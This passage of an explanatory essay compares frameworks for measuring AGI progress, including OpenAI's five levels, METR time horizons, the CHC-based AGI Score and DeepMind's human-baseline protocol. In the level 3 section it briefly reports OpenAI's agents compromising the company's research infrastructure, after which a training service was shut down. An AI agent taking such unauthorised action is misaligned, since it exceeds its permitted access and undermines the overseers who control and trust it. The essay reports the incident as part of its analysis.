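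A system can therefore satisfy a higher level without satisfying the ones below it. AlphaFold, a program that predicts protein structures, helps researchers make discoveries but can't hold a conversation. ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot, could hold a conversation of sorts, which might put it on level 1.

Altman justified the order of the levels by saying, according to Axios, that level 2 "enables level three relatively quickly". Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's chief product officer, explained at the October conference that a model that can reason can break a hard problem into simpler ones and then act on them. This is a sensible engineering prediction about how OpenAI's language models would develop, but it can turn out wrong, and reaching level 4 doesn't prove that a system has mastered level 3.

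Even level 2, which mentions a human standard, leaves an evaluator with a lot to decide. People with doctorates in history and in physics can solve very different problems, and "basic" is vague. The person in the comparison has no tools, but Bloomberg's description leaves open whether the AI may use them. These gaps probably don't matter for GPT-6 Astra. AGI Society lists its score as 97.6% on the top tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of extremely hard mathematics problems, and few people with doctorates could come close. Astra is a Reasoner under almost any interpretation of level 2, at least in mathematics. The vagueness causes more trouble at levels 3 and 4.

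### Level 3 and the meaning of "several days"

The best evidence about level 3 comes from METR, an independent organisation that tests AI systems. METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled human. METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on a set of hard tasks with checkable answers.

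Twenty-seven hours is about 3.4 eight-hour working days. If "several days" means three or more working days, the best public models just qualify as Agents. If it means at least three 24-hour days, or 72 hours, they fall well short.

They also fail half the time at that length. To see how much this matters, suppose that a model has the same chance of making a fatal mistake in every hour's worth of work. Its chance of completing a task that would take a person *t* hours is then

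0.5^(*t*/27).

The formula gives 50% at 27 hours, as it should. Solving for *t* at other success rates gives the longest task a user could hand over at each rate.

| Success rate the user needs | Longest task, in skilled-human time |
|---|---|
| 50% | 27 hours, or 3.4 working days |
| 80% | 8.7 hours, or just over a day |
| 90% | 4.1 hours, or half a day |
| 99% | 23 minutes |

The assumption is crude, since some mistakes can be repaired and some tasks are hard from the start. Still, a model that qualifies as an Agent for a user who can retry failed tasks could fall far short of that level for a user who needs it to succeed the first time.

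OpenAI's records of its own researchers' work also suggest that reliability is the problem. Agents' success rates generally rose between January and July 2026, but according to OpenAI, people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours. Agents that need help within a day's work are not yet acting alone for several days. These figures don't contradict the 27 hours, because they mostly describe older models than the ones METR tested in November, and OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge success. They may better reflect ordinary use, though, because researchers' requests are messier than METR's tasks.

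Bloomberg's wording for level 3, as reprinted by TechCentral, refers to the time the AI spends, whereas METR counts the time a skilled person would need. At the October 2024 conference, Altman talked about agents doing the equivalent of "multiple days of human effort", and imagined one finishing in an hour what would take a person a month. That agent would do extremely well by METR's measure, but it wouldn't reach level 3 by Bloomberg's wording, because it would work for only an hour.

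OpenAI has since introduced another measure, the "agent-workday", which is eight hours of an agent running. By mid-August 2026, its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour, or about 25 hours of running time. Four agents working in parallel for six hours would use three agent-workdays, though none of them would have run for a full eight hours. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* rightly warns that the figure shows how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

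The software around the model, called the harness, can also change the result. In the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, a system explores unfamiliar environments and has to work out the goal without instructions. AGI Society reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on it with a standard harness and 99.9% with one that preserved the model's reasoning between requests. Anyone placing Astra on level 3 would have to decide which setup counts as the system, and OpenAI's scale doesn't specify this.

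A level 3 Agent is supposed to act on a user's behalf, so it also has to do what the user wants, which has little to do with ability. Altman said in 2024 that the capability to control a computer was fairly close, but that safety and trust would take longer. In July 2026 OpenAI discovered that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and temporarily shut down a service used for training. The agents had shown that they could act, but nobody at OpenAI wanted them to do that. The episode counts towards level 3 if the level measures capability, but against it if the level describes a product that people could use safely.

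I'd otherwise put the best public models of late 2026 on level 3 only under a generous reading.

 It counts human working days, accepts failure half the time, and looks only at tasks whose answers someone can check.

### Level 4 and the proofs of October 2026

The evidence for level 4 is more impressive. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released hundreds of AI-generated results in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Twelve days later its models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. The proof also settles two other central conjectures of analysis in every dimension. By the next day OpenAI had a version of the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. It published both versions on 26 October in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*.

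Whether this makes the models Innovators depends on whose description of level 4 one uses:

- OpenAI's document requires only that the AI "can aid in invention". The models pass, but so would a good search engine.
- Bloomberg's story requires new innovations, and a proof that mathematicians had sought for 35 years is surely new.
- The Decoder, a news site that covers AI, described level 4 as making new inventions. A theorem about waves is a discovery, and calling it an invention is a stretch.
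- Altman told the October 2024 conference that the step after agents was a system that could really increase the rate of scientific discovery. The proofs show this for mathematics, but a claim about science in general would need evidence from other fields.

Under most of these descriptions, OpenAI's models had reached level 4 in mathematics by October 2026. The scale doesn't specify how many fields an Innovator must work in. If one field is enough, AlphaFold reached level 4 years earlier.

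It is also unclear whether OpenAI or one of its models would be on level 4. AGI Society notes that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof came from an internal model more capable than GPT-6 Astra, and that Astra helped to formalise and verify it. In July 2024 the executives had placed the whole company on a level, but Altman later placed a single model, o1, on one. The proof counts if the level belongs to the company, but it is little evidence of the level of Astra, the model that the public could use.

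The case for level 4 is thus stronger than the case for level 3, even though level 4 is higher on the scale. This is probably possible because a computer can check mathematical proofs. A model can fail many times and needs only one success, since the checker rejects the failures. An agent that spends three days handling someone's email has no such checker, and a single bad message may cause harm.

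Level 5 still looks some way off, at least if the organisation is OpenAI. Its researchers still set priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to deploy a system, and very little of what its coding agents write is high-level planning. But organisations range from corner shops to governments, and an AI might do the work of a shop long before it could run a laboratory. In 2024 Altman suggested a more precise milestone, an AI that is materially better at AI research than all of OpenAI.

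### The paper that OpenAI did not release

In June 2025 WIRED reported on "Five Levels of General AI Capabilities", an unreleased OpenAI paper with a fuller version of the scale, and described a draft from September 2024. In that draft, a level 1 system could do a wide range of tasks at least as well as a beginner, and a level 2 system could do some tasks that might take a trained expert an hour. The draft used a spectrum instead of a single definition of AGI.

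These descriptions are more useful to an evaluator than the list from July because they roughly identify whom a system is being compared with, and METR knows how to measure what an expert can do in an hour. A model with a 27-hour horizon would far exceed that part of level 2, although the evaluator would still have to choose the tasks and a success rate.

WIRED's sources said the paper could complicate OpenAI's negotiations with Microsoft, because the two companies' contract then had a clause about AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) dates the clause's apparent end to April 2026. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the document was not a scientific research paper and that the five levels were an early attempt to classify stages and terminology. The spokesperson said the company was instead working on empirical ways to evaluate progress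 that others could reproduce.

TMCnet's *OpenAI–Microsoft Rift Centers on AGI Trigger Clause* nevertheless calls the document a research paper. OpenAI's description of the contents matters more than that label. In its reply, OpenAI didn't deny that the draft existed. The reply doesn't establish why OpenAI held the draft back, but it does suggest that the company saw the levels more as a vocabulary than as a measure.

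### A way of talking or a plan for products

Good evidence suggests that OpenAI meant the scale for communication. Executives and other senior leaders put it together and planned to show it to investors. Altman said OpenAI used the levels because the word "AGI" had become overloaded. Names such as "Reasoners" and "Agents" are easy to remember and let the company report progress without claiming to have finished. Goldman (2024), in *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress*, was less satisfied and asked which level was AGI and where superintelligence fitted in.

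But the levels were also a good forecast of the direction OpenAI took. In October 2024 Altman expected agents fairly soon. He was a little less certain about systems that speed up scientific discovery, but he didn't think they would take long. Weil expected 2025 to be the big year for agents. Two years later OpenAI's researchers were using agents every day and its models were proving famous conjectures.

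The scale was still a loose plan. When an interviewer from Latent Space used the levels to ask how OpenAI would design its developer tools, OpenAI's Michelle Pokrass answered that the company started with basic capabilities and built on the ones that proved useful. Altman said that OpenAI often guessed wrong about where research was going and would change everything to follow what worked.

A product plan doesn't need a reference group or a pass mark, because the company only needs to know what to work on next. Leaving them out becomes a serious problem when someone uses the same list to tell the public how capable a system is. OpenAI's newer goals are somewhat better. The "research intern" goal came with a date and a definition that refers to days of a skilled researcher's work, which is more than any of the five levels offered. But OpenAI used its own metrics to decide that it had met the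 goal, as Fortune (2026) noted.

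## Scoring a model on ten human cognitive abilities

The AGI Score has a set of tests, unlike Google DeepMind's grid and OpenAI's five levels. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) described tasks for ten mental abilities, attached points to them, and graded two OpenAI models. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 57%, where 100% would mean AGI. Dan Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit. The 32 co-authors include Gary Marcus, who proposed the five tasks for 2029, and Kevin McGrew, one of the psychologists behind the model of human abilities that the score uses.

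### The Cattell–Horn–Carroll model

The Cattell–Horn–Carroll (CHC) model grew out of doubts about Charles Spearman's single factor, *g*. In the 1940s Raymond Cattell split general intelligence into fluid intelligence, which people use on unfamiliar problems, and crystallised intelligence, which they build up through learning. Cattell's student John Horn added more abilities, such as visual processing and speed, and rejected a general factor above them. John Carroll arrived at a similar list by reanalysing more than 460 sets of test scores for his 1993 book *Human Cognitive Abilities*, but kept a general factor at the top. McGrew and others later merged the two accounts.

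The merged model has three layers. The top layer is *g*. The middle layer contains the broad abilities, such as fluid reasoning and working memory. *From Checklists to Clusters* (Reynolds, 2025) counts about 16 of them. The bottom layer contains dozens of narrow abilities, such as induction, which is working out a rule from examples. In the earlier invented example with five people, the word factor and the shape factor would be broad abilities.

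Clinical psychologists widely use the CHC model. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, almost all the major intelligence tests that a clinician gives to one person at a time moved towards CHC in the late 1990s and 2000s, openly or in effect. Clinicians often care more about the profile of scores than the total, because a child who reasons well but has a poor working memory needs different help from one who is average at both.

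Hendrycks and colleagues call Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory the most empirically validated model of human cognition, but they also refer readers to two critiques of it from 2019.

### From a map of people to a test for machines

Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as an AI that is at least as versatile and proficient in its thinking as a well-educated adult. The standard is one individual, not the combined knowledge of all well-educated adults. It also puts a ceiling on each ability. Mathematics stops at undergraduate calculus, so a model that proves famous conjectures gets the same 10 points as one that can only pass a calculus course. Hendrycks and colleagues say the total score doesn't directly predict how much work AI will automate.

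The ten abilities do not match the CHC model's broad abilities one for one. "Speed", for example, combines two CHC abilities and part of a third. The score leaves out touch and movement because it is meant to measure the mind, not the body. The appendices list a matching CHC ability for most tasks, but not for four additions worth 10 points in total: theory of mind (working out what other people know or want), planning, avoiding made-up facts, and having a natural-sounding voice.

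The score also replaces the top layer, *g*, with a plain sum of the ten abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues weight the abilities equally because they don't know whether fluid reasoning matters as much in AI as in people. In people, it predicts performance on other mental tests well, which might justify giving it more points, but they point out that the same may not hold for AI. The weights within an ability are less even. Visual working memory gets 4 points and textual working memory gets 2, partly because the reading tests already require memory for text.

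For each part of an ability, the AGI Score provides a short description, some example questions, and often an existing benchmark with a pass mark. It has no fixed dataset to download and run, so a person decides whether the model can do the task, using the best tests available at the time. In the AI Frontiers article *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, the team says it graded GPT-4 and GPT-5 by testing them with targeted benchmarks in each ability.

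Grading by hand lets a grader who suspects contamination reword the questions and see whether the model still gets them right. It should also keep the definition from going out of date when one benchmark becomes too easy. However, the result depends on the grader.

### The scores of GPT-4 and GPT-5

These results date from October 2025, and the project's website lists scores for only these two models. One point is 1% of the AGI Score.

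| Ability (10 points each) | Parts and their points | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | common sense 2, science 2, social science 2, history 2, culture 2 | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | letters and words 1, reading 3, writing 3, English usage 3 | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | arithmetic 2, algebra 2, geometry 2, probability 2, calculus 2 | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | deduction 2, induction 4, theory of mind 2, planning 1, adaptation 1 | 0 | 7 |
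| Working memory | text 2, sound 2, images and video 4, combinations of these 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | associations 4, gist 3, exact recall 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | fluency 6, avoiding made-up facts 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | perception 4, generating images and video 3, reasoning 2, scanning 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | speech sounds 1, speech recognition 4, voice 3, rhythm 1, music 1 | 0 | 6 |
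| Speed | ten kinds of quick task, 1 each | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

GPT-5 scored 30 points higher than GPT-4. Thirteen of those points came from reasoning and mathematics, and ten came from seeing and hearing, where Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-4 a zero because it could not process images or sound. So at least a third of the gain reflects new kinds of input and output rather than better thinking.

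Three abilities did not improve. Two of them are long-term memory storage (learning something new and keeping it) and long-term memory retrieval (finding what is already there). On retrieval, both models could list ideas quickly but made up facts too often to get any of the 4 points for accuracy. One example question asks about Napoleon's strategy in a South African campaign that never took place.

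Some reports give GPT-5 a score of 58%, which comes from the paper's first version. That version's summary table listed 5 points for GPT-5's working memory, but the detailed table listed 2 for text, 0 for sound, 1 for images and video, and 1 for combinations, which add up to 4. Hendrycks and colleagues later put 4 in both tables, which lowered the overall score to 57%. The detailed scores stayed the same, so this looks like a corrected error rather than a regrading. Some work based on the first version, such as Fourati's *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025), uses the older figure.

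The revision also redefined general knowledge from things familiar to most members of society to things familiar to most well-educated people. The new wording fits the definition of AGI better, but it sets a higher standard, and the knowledge scores did not change.

### On-the-spot reasoning: from 0 to 7

On-the-spot reasoning is the score's version of fluid intelligence. It has five parts, mostly with numerical pass marks.

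| Part | Points | Test and pass mark | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deduction | 2 | 86% on LogiQA 2.0, a set of logic questions | 0 | 2 |
| Induction | 4 | percentile on Raven's Progressive Matrices | 0 | 2 |
| Theory of mind | 2 | 87.5% on FANToM and 85.4% on ToMBench | 0 | 2 |
| Planning | 1 | 90% on Natural Plan and 90% on PlanBench's block-stacking problems | 0 | 1 |
| Adaptation | 1 | fewer than 15 errors on the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test | 0 | 0 |

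In a typical theory-of-mind question, Mary picks up a can of Pringles in a supermarket and walks to the till. The crisps inside are mouldy, and the model has to answer whether Mary knows this. The correct answer is "no", because she can't see into the can. A model that answers "yes" has failed to separate the information in the question from what Mary knows.

In one planning question, the model must schedule a 14-day trip with 4 days in London, 5 in Bucharest and 7 in Reykjavik. The traveller has to meet a friend in Bucharest between days 10 and 14, and the only direct flights connect London with the other two cities. The stays add up to 16 days, so the plan works only if each travel day counts for both cities. The answer is Reykjavik on days 1 to 7, London on days 7 to 10 and Bucharest on days 10 to 14.

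Induction is the only part that compares the model with a distribution of people. In a Raven's puzzle, the test-taker sees a grid of patterns with one missing and works out the missing one. Hendrycks and colleagues have two private sets of these puzzles, each in pictures and in words. For each format, they average the model's percentiles on the two sets and give no points below the 50th percentile, 1 point from the 50th, and 2 from the 90th. Keeping the puzzles private makes it harder for a company to train on them, but it also prevents anyone else from repeating the test.

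GPT-5 got 2 of the 4 points. The published table doesn't show whether it reached the 90th percentile on one format and was below average on the other, or was moderately good at both.

GPT-5's one complete failure was adaptation. In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, a person sorts cards by colour, shape or number without being told which rule applies. They are told only whether each choice is right or wrong, and the rule changes without warning. Doing well requires no knowledge, but the person must be ready to drop a rule that has stopped working.

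The rise from 0 to 7 probably exaggerates how much the models' reasoning improved. Most of these parts have no partial credit, so a model that gets 85% on the logic questions earns nothing for deduction, while one that gets 86% earns both points. GPT-4 scored zero because it missed every pass mark, perhaps narrowly in some cases. The score tables list only points, so they don't show how close it came.

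### Long-term memory storage: still 0

In every memory test, the grader shows the model something, ends the session, and asks about it in a new session after "48 hours' worth of experiences" or, for some tests, a week's worth. The model may not use external tools such as internet search.

Remembering associations is worth 4 points. The model might have to match several voices to the speakers' names, or use a cipher it learned by name two days before. In another test, a user mentions going from 155 to 160 pounds and a week later asks for their body mass index. The model should use the new weight without a reminder.

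The model can earn three points for remembering gist. After 48 hours, it has to answer questions about the plot and characters of a 3,000-word story and a film, and recall what it discussed with a user and in what order.

The last three are for exact recall of a short text, a set of items and a design. The text could be a phone number, a limerick or a three-step proof, the set might be 10 to 20 words, and the design could be a circuit diagram. The set is the only part of memory storage for which the appendix gives a numerical pass mark. The model must score at least 90% on both recall (the share of the original words it names) and precision (the share of the words it names that were in the set). With 20 words, a model that names 18 of them and adds two wrong ones just passes, because both figures are 18/20. If it adds a third wrong word, its precision falls to 18/21, or 86%, and it fails.

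GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero on every test, for the same reason. What they learned in training is fixed in their weights, the numbers inside the network. With tools switched off, anything a user tells them afterwards stays in the text of that conversation and doesn't carry over to a new session.

For a model of this design, the ten points depend on whether it can store new experiences, not on many separate skills. A later model with this ability might gain most of them at once, which would raise its AGI Score by several points. A further dispute about what these tests measure is whether a system that saves notes to a file should count as having such a memory.

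For a model that does have a memory, the delay would need a clearer definition. One grader might wait two days, while another might try to give the model as much material as a person takes in over that time. Speech at 150 words a minute for two waking days of 16 hours comes to 288,000 words. Remembering a limerick after taking in that much could be much harder than remembering it after two days of doing nothing.

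### The well-educated adult who scores 100%

Hendrycks and colleagues explain that a score of 100% describes a "highly proficient" person who has mastered everything in the tests, not simply someone with a degree. For example, a history graduate who remembers school mathematics but never took calculus would score 5 out of 10 in mathematics: 2 points for arithmetic, 1 each for algebra, geometry and probability, and none for calculus. The second point in algebra and geometry requires solving competition problems, and in probability it requires undergraduate calculations.

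Some of the scoring rules guarantee that ordinary people lose points. On each of the ten speed tests, a model gets a point if it is at least as fast as the average well-educated adult. About half of well-educated adults are slower than average on any given test, so as a group they would average about 5 points out of 10. The same reasoning applies to two other parts of the score.

| Part | Points | Standard | Average score of the people who set the standard |
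|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 10 | at least as fast as the average well-educated adult | about 5 |
| Fluency | 6 | at least as good as the typical well-educated adult | about 3 |
| Induction | 4 | in each format, 1 point from the 50th percentile and 2 from the 90th | 1.2 |

For induction, half of the comparison group scores 0 in each format, 40% score 1 point and 10% score 2. The average is 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6 points per format, or 1.2 for both. Across the three parts, the people used as the standard would average about 9 points out of 20. The comparison group for induction is described only as "a human population", so well-educated adults might do better on it.

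Other parts require less than a good education provides. A model gets full marks for science if it is proficient in two of physics, chemistry and biology, and full marks for history if it is proficient in two of four branches. Proficiency usually means scoring a 5, the top grade, on an Advanced Placement exam, which American students take at the end of secondary school. Often about a fifth of the students who take an exam score a 5.

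The AGI Score therefore has no single human standard. It requires average speed, puzzle solving in the top tenth, and nearly perfect recall of a word list after two days, which I suspect few graduates could manage. Few people would meet every standard at once. GPT-5's score of 57% still has meaning, but it doesn't put GPT-5 57% of the way to an average graduate, who would also score below 100%. Nobody knows how far below, because Hendrycks and colleagues did not give the whole set of tests to a group of people.

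They also acknowledge other limits. The knowledge tests cover only some subjects, and the score ignores physical skills such as control of the body. The examples are in English, and the ones about current affairs and popular culture lean towards the United States. Some examples lean towards one person's hobbies. One question about popular culture asks whether a piece of game music is widely known, and several of the sounds for the memory test come from video games such as Portal and Super Metroid. Someone who has played those games would probably find the sounds easier to remember.

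### How far apart could two graders be?

Hendrycks and colleagues say anyone can grade a system by hand. They accept that different people may reach different totals, and leave readers to decide whether a grader's judgement is reasonable. They don't estimate how much the totals might differ.

By a rough estimate, the appendices give no numerical pass mark for 51 of the 100 points. The largest groups of these points are for speed (10), memory storage (9), working memory (8), and hearing and speaking (6). The standard for speed is the average well-educated adult, but the grader has to find out how fast that adult is. To award the 2 points for natural speech, the grader has to decide whether a voice sounds "natural and not robotic".

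Suppose these are 51 separate one-point decisions, and two graders disagree on a share *d* of them. If each disagreement is equally likely to favour either grader, most of them cancel out, and the difference between the two totals has a standard deviation of √(51 × *d*). If the same grader is stricter in every disagreement, the expected difference is 51 × *d*.

| Share of decisions in dispute | Typical difference if disagreements are random | Expected difference if one grader is always stricter |
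|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.3 points | 5 points |
| 20% | 3.2 points | 10 points |

The graders' general strictness therefore matters more than their occasional disagreements. The differences between graders' scores would probably be somewhat smaller for GPT-5, since nobody would dispute its zeros for memory storage. Even a 10-point difference wouldn't change the order of GPT-4 and GPT-5, which are 30 points apart, but it could easily reverse the order of two models released a few months apart.

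Numerical pass marks don't entirely remove the problem. To get the 4 points for not making up facts, a model must have a hallucination rate below 5% on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, but the appendix doesn't define the rate. If a model answers 40 of 100 questions correctly and 4 incorrectly, and declines the rest, its rate is 4% of all the questions, which passes, but 9% of the 44 it tried to answer, which fails. Two careful graders with the same data could therefore give it scores 4 points apart. This ambiguity probably didn't affect the scores of GPT-4 or GPT-5, which both hallucinated often, but it will matter for models that decline more questions.

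Some pass marks are sufficient for a model to earn the points, while others are only necessary. A model that reaches 86% on the logic questions gets its points unless the grader suspects memorisation. If a model passes both theory-of-mind benchmarks, the grader may still withhold the points after trying other questions.

Graders also have to choose a mode. GPT-5 was tested in "Auto" mode, which sets the thinking time automatically. Longer thinking might help with planning, but it counts against the model on the speed tests. GPT-5 might lose some of its 3 points for speed if a grader used the slower "thinking" mode throughout, and a grader who switched modes between tests could produce a total that no single mode achieves.

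*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which audits several definitions of AGI, gives this one partial credit for stability. Its strength is that the list of abilities comes from a theory the score's developers can't rewrite to suit themselves. But they, or whoever applies the score, still choose how to adapt the human tests, how to weight them and what memory a model may use. The audit also finds it unclear whether a model only has to perform well when someone prompts it.

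A post on the forum LessWrong, *a bad definition of agi*, criticizes the rules about outside help. The memory tests forbid tools on the grounds that they hide a weakness, but GPT-5 was allowed to use chain of thought, the working a model writes out before it answers. The post argues that this also uses a strength in writing to cover a weakness in logic. A sensible rule could allow chain of thought because the model produces it and forbid search because the results come from outside, but the appendices don't follow this rule consistently. They allow search for questions about current affairs and forbid it for the other knowledge questions that mention it.

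Reynolds objects to testing a system only once. If a model scored 70% on reasoning problems today and 30% on similar ones tomorrow, a single test would show only one of those scores. A drop that large seems unlikely if the model's weights haven't changed, unless the first score depended on something in the conversation that was gone the next day. A second test would reveal that kind of dependence. Reynolds suggests repeating the tests after a delay and under changed conditions, then reporting how stable the profile is.

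Hendrycks and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply to these critics. Their position that readers can judge the grader for themselves would be stronger if readers could see the model's answers as well as the points. It would also help to run a small trial in which two people grade the same answers independently, as psychologists do to check a scoring guide. The paper reports no such trial.

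## Measuring people on the same tasks to get a human baseline

A model's percentage on a test is the share of tasks it solved. Comparing that figure with human performance requires giving people the same tasks, which Hendrycks and colleagues did not do for the AGI Score as a whole.

A human baseline should show how well individual people score, not only that people can solve the tasks. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that when the developers of ARC-AGI-2, a successor to the ARC-AGI-1 visual puzzles, tested it on people with no prior training, they could solve every puzzle. The top score in that year's contest, which drew 1,455 teams, was 24%. The winning program may well have scored far below the average person, but the human result doesn't establish that. If ten people try ten puzzles and each solves a different one, together they solve every puzzle, but each scores 10% and a program that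 solves two beats them all. The group would also solve every puzzle if each person solved all ten, but then the same program would have the lowest score.

Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that earlier attempts to measure progress towards AGI, such as the AGI Score, miss parts of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with people. The second criticism of the AGI Score is fair, although a few of its parts, such as speed and induction, do refer to human averages or percentiles. The protocol they proposed in March 2026 is meant to fix both problems.

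### Ten faculties

The protocol starts from a list of ten mental abilities, or "faculties". Eight are basic, and the other two, problem solving and social cognition, are composites that each require several basic faculties at once. The last column of the table gives the approximate equivalents in the AGI Score, which divides the mind differently.

| Faculty | What it covers | Closest part of the AGI Score |
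|---|---|---|
| Perception | taking in images, sound and text | visual processing, auditory processing, reading |
| Generation | producing text, speech and actions | writing, voice, generating images and video |
| Attention | focusing on what matters and ignoring distractions | none of its own |
| Learning | acquiring knowledge and skills | long-term memory storage |
| Memory | keeping and retrieving information | general knowledge, working memory, long-term memory |
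| Reasoning | drawing valid conclusions | deduction and induction |
| Metacognition | monitoring and controlling one's own thinking | none of its own |
| Executive functions | planning, inhibition, switching between approaches | planning and adaptation |
| Problem solving (composite) | solving problems in particular domains | mathematics |
| Social cognition (composite) | interpreting social information and responding well | theory of mind |

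The biggest change is in which abilities get a separate result. Planning and adaptation are worth 2 of the AGI Score's 100 points, and so is theory of mind, so a model could fail completely at either and lose only 2 points. In the 2026 list, executive functions and social cognition are each one of ten faculties, so the same failure would be as visible as a failure of reasoning. Attention and metacognition are also separate faculties. The AGI Score comes closest to measuring metacognition with its 4 points for not making up facts, since a model that can detect gaps in its knowledge can decline to answer. Mathematics, which is a tenth of the AGI Score, becomes one of many domains within problem solving.

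Burnell and colleagues combine three memory headings into one. Psychologists usually separate short-term from long-term memory, but Burnell and colleagues point out that this split describes mechanisms in the human brain, which an AI may not share. They prefer to measure how much a system remembers, for how long and how accurately. They also include abilities that people rarely think of as skills, such as discarding outdated information and remembering to buy milk on reaching the shop. They keep learning separate from memory because a system can fail at one without failing at the other. It might recall old facts but be unable to update them, which is a learning problem, or pick up a new fact and later lose it, which is a memory problem.

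The protocol calls for measuring speed across all ten faculties, though speed is not itself a faculty. A system that fixes a coding bug in one minute is much more useful than one that takes six hours, even if both fixes are correct. Speed is measured separately from accuracy so that a slow, accurate system and a fast, careless one can't get the same result.

Generation, one of the items in the list, includes controlling a body or a robot, which both the Levels of AGI and the AGI Score leave out. An evaluator would have to decide whether a chatbot with no body should lose marks for lacking this ability.

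The list is also partly a hypothesis. Burnell and colleagues expect that a system with a serious weakness in any faculty will be unable to do some real-world tasks that most people can do. This is plausible for planning, since a system that can't plan would probably struggle with a long project. They acknowledge that researchers still have to show how each faculty relates to practical work.

### Choosing the tasks

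The protocol has three stages: test the system, test people on the same tasks, and plot the system's results against theirs. For the first stage, Burnell and colleagues set five requirements for the tasks:

- Each task should isolate a particular ability, so that a poor result identifies the weakness.
- The tasks should be private, to prevent contamination.
- An independent third party should audit both the tasks and the results.
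- The tasks should range from easy to very hard for people.
- They should vary in format, for example by mixing multiple-choice questions with open ones, because a quirk of one format can raise or lower scores.

Privacy and auditing belong together. An auditor could inspect private tasks, such as the AGI Score's induction puzzles, without publishing them.

The range of difficulty matters because a percentile counts only the people that the system outperforms. Suppose 60% of people get full marks on an easy test. A system that also gets full marks outperforms only the other 40%, so no system can score above the 40th percentile. An easy test can therefore reveal a weakness, but only a test that most people find difficult can show that a system is exceptionally good. The evaluator also needs a rule for ties, because counting each tie as half a win, a common convention in statistics, would put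 the same system at the 70th percentile.

Many of these tasks don't exist yet. According to Burnell and colleagues, useful benchmarks cover problem solving, perception and knowledge of the world, but there are large gaps in metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. Many of the good benchmarks are also fully public.

### Testing the people

In the second stage, a large group of people does the same tasks under the same conditions as the AI, including any worked examples it gets. Burnell and colleagues propose a demographically representative sample of adults who have at least finished upper secondary school, the equivalent of a US high-school diploma. They want the sample to capture the full range of human ability. They require the schooling because real-world situations often call for knowledge that people develop fully only as adults, usually with the help of formal education.

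They don't specify how large the sample should be, but the size limits what a percentile can show. If a system truly outperforms a share *p* of the population, and the evaluator tests *n* randomly chosen people, the standard error of the measured share is

√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

For a system at the true median, the standard error of the measured percentile is 5 percentage points with 100 people and 1.6 with 1,000. The measured percentile would usually fall between 40 and 60 with 100 people and between 47 and 53 with 1,000. A hundred people are enough to tell a mediocre system from an excellent one, but not to decide whether a system has just passed the median.

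Comparing a system with the best performers requires a larger sample of people. A random sample of 100 has a 37% chance (0.99^100) of including nobody from the top 1% of the population. A system could then beat everyone in the sample without being better than the top 1%. Even a sample of 1,000 would include only about ten people from that group.

A sample also has to be representative of a particular population, and the protocol doesn't name a country. Schooling differs between countries, so the same system could rank at a different percentile against a representative sample of adults in Japan than against one of adults in Brazil.

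### Drawing the profile

In the third stage, the evaluator calculates a score on each faculty for every person and for the system, then finds the system's percentile. The simplest way to get a faculty score is to combine the results of all its tasks. Burnell and colleagues suggest that item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing, could work better. It estimates each test-taker's ability and each question's difficulty together. In its simplest form, the chance of a correct answer is

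1/(1 + e^(*d* − *a*)),

where *a* is the test-taker's ability and *d* is the question's difficulty on the same scale. Someone whose ability is one unit above the difficulty has a 73% chance, and someone one unit below has a 27% chance.

Few volunteers would sit through every test for ten faculties, but the method can place people on one scale even if they answer different but overlapping sets of questions. However, the simple formula assumes that questions that are hard for one test-taker are hard for all. Machines often break this assumption by failing at things that people find easy.

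Each percentile should come with an estimate of its uncertainty. Burnell and colleagues name two main sources of uncertainty besides weak construct validity. The tasks may be poor or too similar to one another, and a generative AI may give very different answers when it repeats the same task. If one system is at the 55th percentile for attention and another is at the 60th, each give or take 10 points, these results give no good reason to prefer either system.

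The paper illustrates the results with three hypothetical systems. It doesn't score a real one.

| Hypothetical profile | Burnell and colleagues' interpretation |
|---|---|
| Below the human median on at least one faculty | significant weaknesses, and likely to struggle in at least some real-world contexts |
| Above the median on all ten | matches at least half of the sample across the faculties, and likely to do well in many contexts |
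| At the 99th percentile on all ten | matches almost anyone in the sample, though this needs further scrutiny |

The first description would also fit nearly everyone in the human sample, so a system with that profile might have abilities no more uneven than those of its users. How far the system falls below the median, and on which faculty, matters more than whether it falls below the median at all.

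In the second profile, a system scores above the median on all ten faculties. It outperforms at least half of the people on each faculty, but not necessarily the same half each time, so many people could still beat it on at least one.

The third profile in the accompanying chart shows a system that outscores the best person in the sample on every faculty. Burnell and colleagues considered making that the test, but a sample's maximum depends on one person, and its uncertainty is hard to estimate. Whether AGI begins at the median, the 99th percentile or somewhere else is a separate decision.

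### How the reference group moves the bar

The 2023 Levels of AGI mostly use skilled adults as the reference group, while the 2026 protocol uses a broad sample of people, so the same test result can fall at very different percentiles.

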